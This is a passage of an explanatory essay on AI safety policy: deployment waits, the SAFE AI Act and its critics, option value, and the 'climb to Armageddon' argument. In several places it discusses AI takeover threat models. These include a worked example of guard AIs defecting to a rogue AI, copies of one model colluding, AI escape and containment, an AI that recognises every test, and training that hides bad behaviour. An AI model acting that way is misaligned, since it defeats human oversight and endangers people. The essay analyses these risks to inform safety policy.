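Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the delay to office automation ranges up to five months. Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only two or three days in the same model, though Lifland thinks that is slightly too low. The two sets of estimates agree partly because they rest on the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only a little worse, while the new one waits. If the estimates are roughly correct, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

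The wait may be useful mainly because it allows time for testing. A similar proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), suggests that a company should register a fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor and then use that version only for testing for a fixed number of days. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models, such as those involving memory, long tasks or many agents, take longer to appear. Even 90 days might be too short. One of the Claude break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic wasn't looking for it during most of that time.

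The SAFE AI Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further and limit the growth of capability itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a discussion draft under which a federal agency could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The agency could also set bounds on what goes into development and require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, call the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for what states may require (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

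Hashim and colleagues say the draft's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the government could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index followed its trend from before November, it would rise by about 21 points in that time, four times the jump that Claude Fable 5.2 made over its predecessors.

### What the critics say

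David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks the fears are overblown and has said "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In response to the September essay, he said companies worried about their pace should slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rather discipline AI companies through product liability, the rule that makers pay for the harm their products cause, than through a system of government approval. Axios reported in December that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to their own advantage.

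Liability can work well when a mistake leaves someone able to sue and a court able to make the company pay. It protects poorly against a failed critical try, since nobody would collect the damages. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid disasters that would cost far more than that. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

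Sacks's objection about competition is harder to dismiss. In October, he complained about an earlier draft bill from Anthropic that counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought the rule would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit does cover more companies that are far behind the leaders. A limit that moved with the most capable models would avoid this, and the waiting period applies only to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones.

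Some people who take the danger much more seriously than Sacks does also distrust the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. On this view, the industry shouldn't set its own pace.

Others think a slower pace is the wrong goal. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h doesn't avert the danger if the driver can't see the edge, and Häggström says Amodei's offer is closer to 85 km/h. If superintelligence is six generations of models away, as Häggström supposes, six 14-day waits add only 84 days. The comparison is fair if developers learn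 nothing on the way, but slowing down helps a driver who can see a short distance ahead. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how far ahead developers can see.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Both think the available time depends on China. They disagree mainly about how much time safety needs and whether a deal is possible.

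### Making sure that no AI could win alone

Pacing gives people more time to prepare for a critical try. Carlsmith wants no single AI ever to be able to take over. People would then avoid one kind of critical try, because their safety would depend on limits to what each AI can do instead of on what it wants.

This is already how people are safe from one another. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* observes that nobody today could take over the world without other people's cooperation. It suggests asking how much of our comfort about this comes from people's good motives rather than from other things, and whether those other things would also hold for AIs.

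One difference is that the strength people need would probably come from other AIs. Suppose that people's own resources are worth 40 units, the AIs guarding them are worth 60, and a rogue AI is worth 50. With loyal guards, people have twice the rogue's strength. If a fraction x of the guards changes sides, the two sides are equal when

$$40 + 60(1-x) = 50 + 60x$$

This gives x of about 0.42, so people would keep the advantage until about two fifths of their guards defected. That margin seems comfortable if the guards decide separately, as human soldiers more or less do, but thousands of copies of the same model may all make the same choice. If half of the guards were copies of one model, people would again be relying on that model's motives.

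The plan still has value because a takeover would require several kinds of AI to fail together, and people would have more chances to notice. It works best if different developers build the guards using different training methods, and if people hold a large share of the strength themselves. In the example, people would need no guards if their own resources were worth more than 50.

### What an irreversible choice costs

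Waiting has a value that a simple comparison of benefits and harms leaves out. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), with decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Someone who leaves the land alone can still develop it next year, but development can't be undone. An irreversible choice made now therefore gives up the chance to use any information that arrives later, and that loss counts against it even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

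Suppose a powerful AI has an 80% chance of being safe and is otherwise dangerous. It brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 300 if it isn't. Waiting a year reduces the benefit by 10.

| Choice | If safe (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it now | +100 | −300 | +20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, use it | +90 | −300 | +12 |
| Wait, learn which it is, use it only if safe | +90 | 0 | +72 |

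Someone who only compares using the AI with never using it will go ahead, because 20 is more than nothing. If people would learn nothing during the year, they should go ahead now, since waiting would lose 8. But if they would learn the answer by the end of the year, waiting is better by 52. The prospect of learning adds 60 to what they give up by acting now, which is Arrow and Fisher's extra cost.

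The extra loss depends on how much people learn. If a dangerous AI has a probability r of revealing itself during the year, waiting is worth 12 + 60r on average, which exceeds 20 when r is more than about 13%. So fairly poor tests would justify the wait here. If the AI recognises every test, r is zero and the time spent on the tests is wasted.

The example also assumes that nothing else changes during the year of waiting. A rival might use the same AI without checking it, in which case waiting would not avoid the loss of 300. Delay can also be irreversible, because people may die while others wait for evidence. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

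### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky focused on this drawback in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked the rule that nobody may try something new until they have shown it is safe, which he called "trial without error". New technology creates dangers but also removes old ones, and people can't find out which effect is larger without trying it. For example, if a medicine would save 10,000 lives a year and regulators take three extra years to approve it, 30,000 people die. Nobody knows who they are, so they count for less in public debate than the victims of a side effect.

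Wildavsky also thought that people can't foresee most dangers, and that money spent on preventing the wrong ones can't be used to cope with the real one. He preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it, except where people can predict a danger well enough to prevent it. The history of factors of safety supports him, because engineers learned how wind affects bridges from the bridges that fell.

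His method relies on errors that are small enough to survive. It is therefore a strong argument against stopping safe trials of weak AIs, since without them people would know less when they face the first dangerous AI. It gives only weak support for going ahead with a critical try, because there may be nobody left afterward to recover from a failure. Arrow and Fisher's result applies to the opposite cases, since the extra cost they found arises only when people can't undo a choice. The two arguments conflict when nobody knows whether a given release is a critical try, which is likely to be the usual situation as AI approaches the dangerous level.

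### Whether safety measures make failure worse

A stranger objection is that every way of adding a margin could do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, only postpone it until she is high enough to die, so a friend shouldn't hand it over. Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

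1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting anything directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject, and they sort the possible replies into three groups.

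Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can get. They also argue that safety takes more precision than causing damage, and that even if safety keeps pace with the danger on average, a brief lapse would be enough for disaster. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make one certain, since the total risk stays small if each generation of AI is enough safer than the last. Even if the risk stayed fixed at 0.1% a year, the chance of a failure would take almost 700 years to reach 50%.

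However, the argument doesn't need certainty. Suppose that without a safety measure, an early failure kills 10,000 people, and that with it, there is only a one in 10,000 chance of a failure, but that failure would kill a billion. The measure raises the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 100,000. So rejecting the first premise isn't enough to defeat the argument if the later failure could be far larger.

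A second group of replies relies on mitigation, limiting the damage once a failure has begun. This challenges the second premise, and Cappelen and colleagues partly accept it. If the climber had handles along the rock face, she would be less likely to fall and could grab one on the way down, so she might be better off despite climbing higher. Containment that both helps prevent an AI's escape and slows it afterwards would be like the handles. But Cappelen and colleagues warn that mitigation might make the time of failure less predictable. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 causes 25 units of damage. An equal chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 causes 41 units on average, although the average date is still year 5.

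The argument is weakest against the replies Cappelen and colleagues call holism, which consider what happens after the first failure. A climber who falls from four feet stops climbing, but an early AI disaster would prevent a later one only if people then stopped or learned enough to avoid it. Otherwise they would suffer both the small disaster and the large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which saving a village from a terrorist makes the first successful attack a larger one but still saves the village. They agree that such cases are complicated, and they doubt that people would learn fast enough from a failure to keep up with AI. But this doubt also counts against their own conclusion, because an early failure does less good if people learn less from it.

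The break-ins of 2026 were far too mild to count as failures under the paper's definition. They led to calls for a slower pace, new monitoring and draft laws. But the companies kept releasing stronger models, so the break-ins slowed AI development a little at most.

The third premise is true of only some safety measures. It holds for a monitor that makes a company confident enough to run a much stronger AI, because the company has then given up its margin for more capability. It doesn't hold for a limit on capability, which means that any failure would involve a weaker AI. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument, so even if it were sound, it would support slowing AI development more than carelessness.

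The argument probably applies best to training that removes bad behaviour in tests but leaves its cause in place. Such training prevents the small failures that would have warned people, so they may give the AI more power before the first failure they notice.
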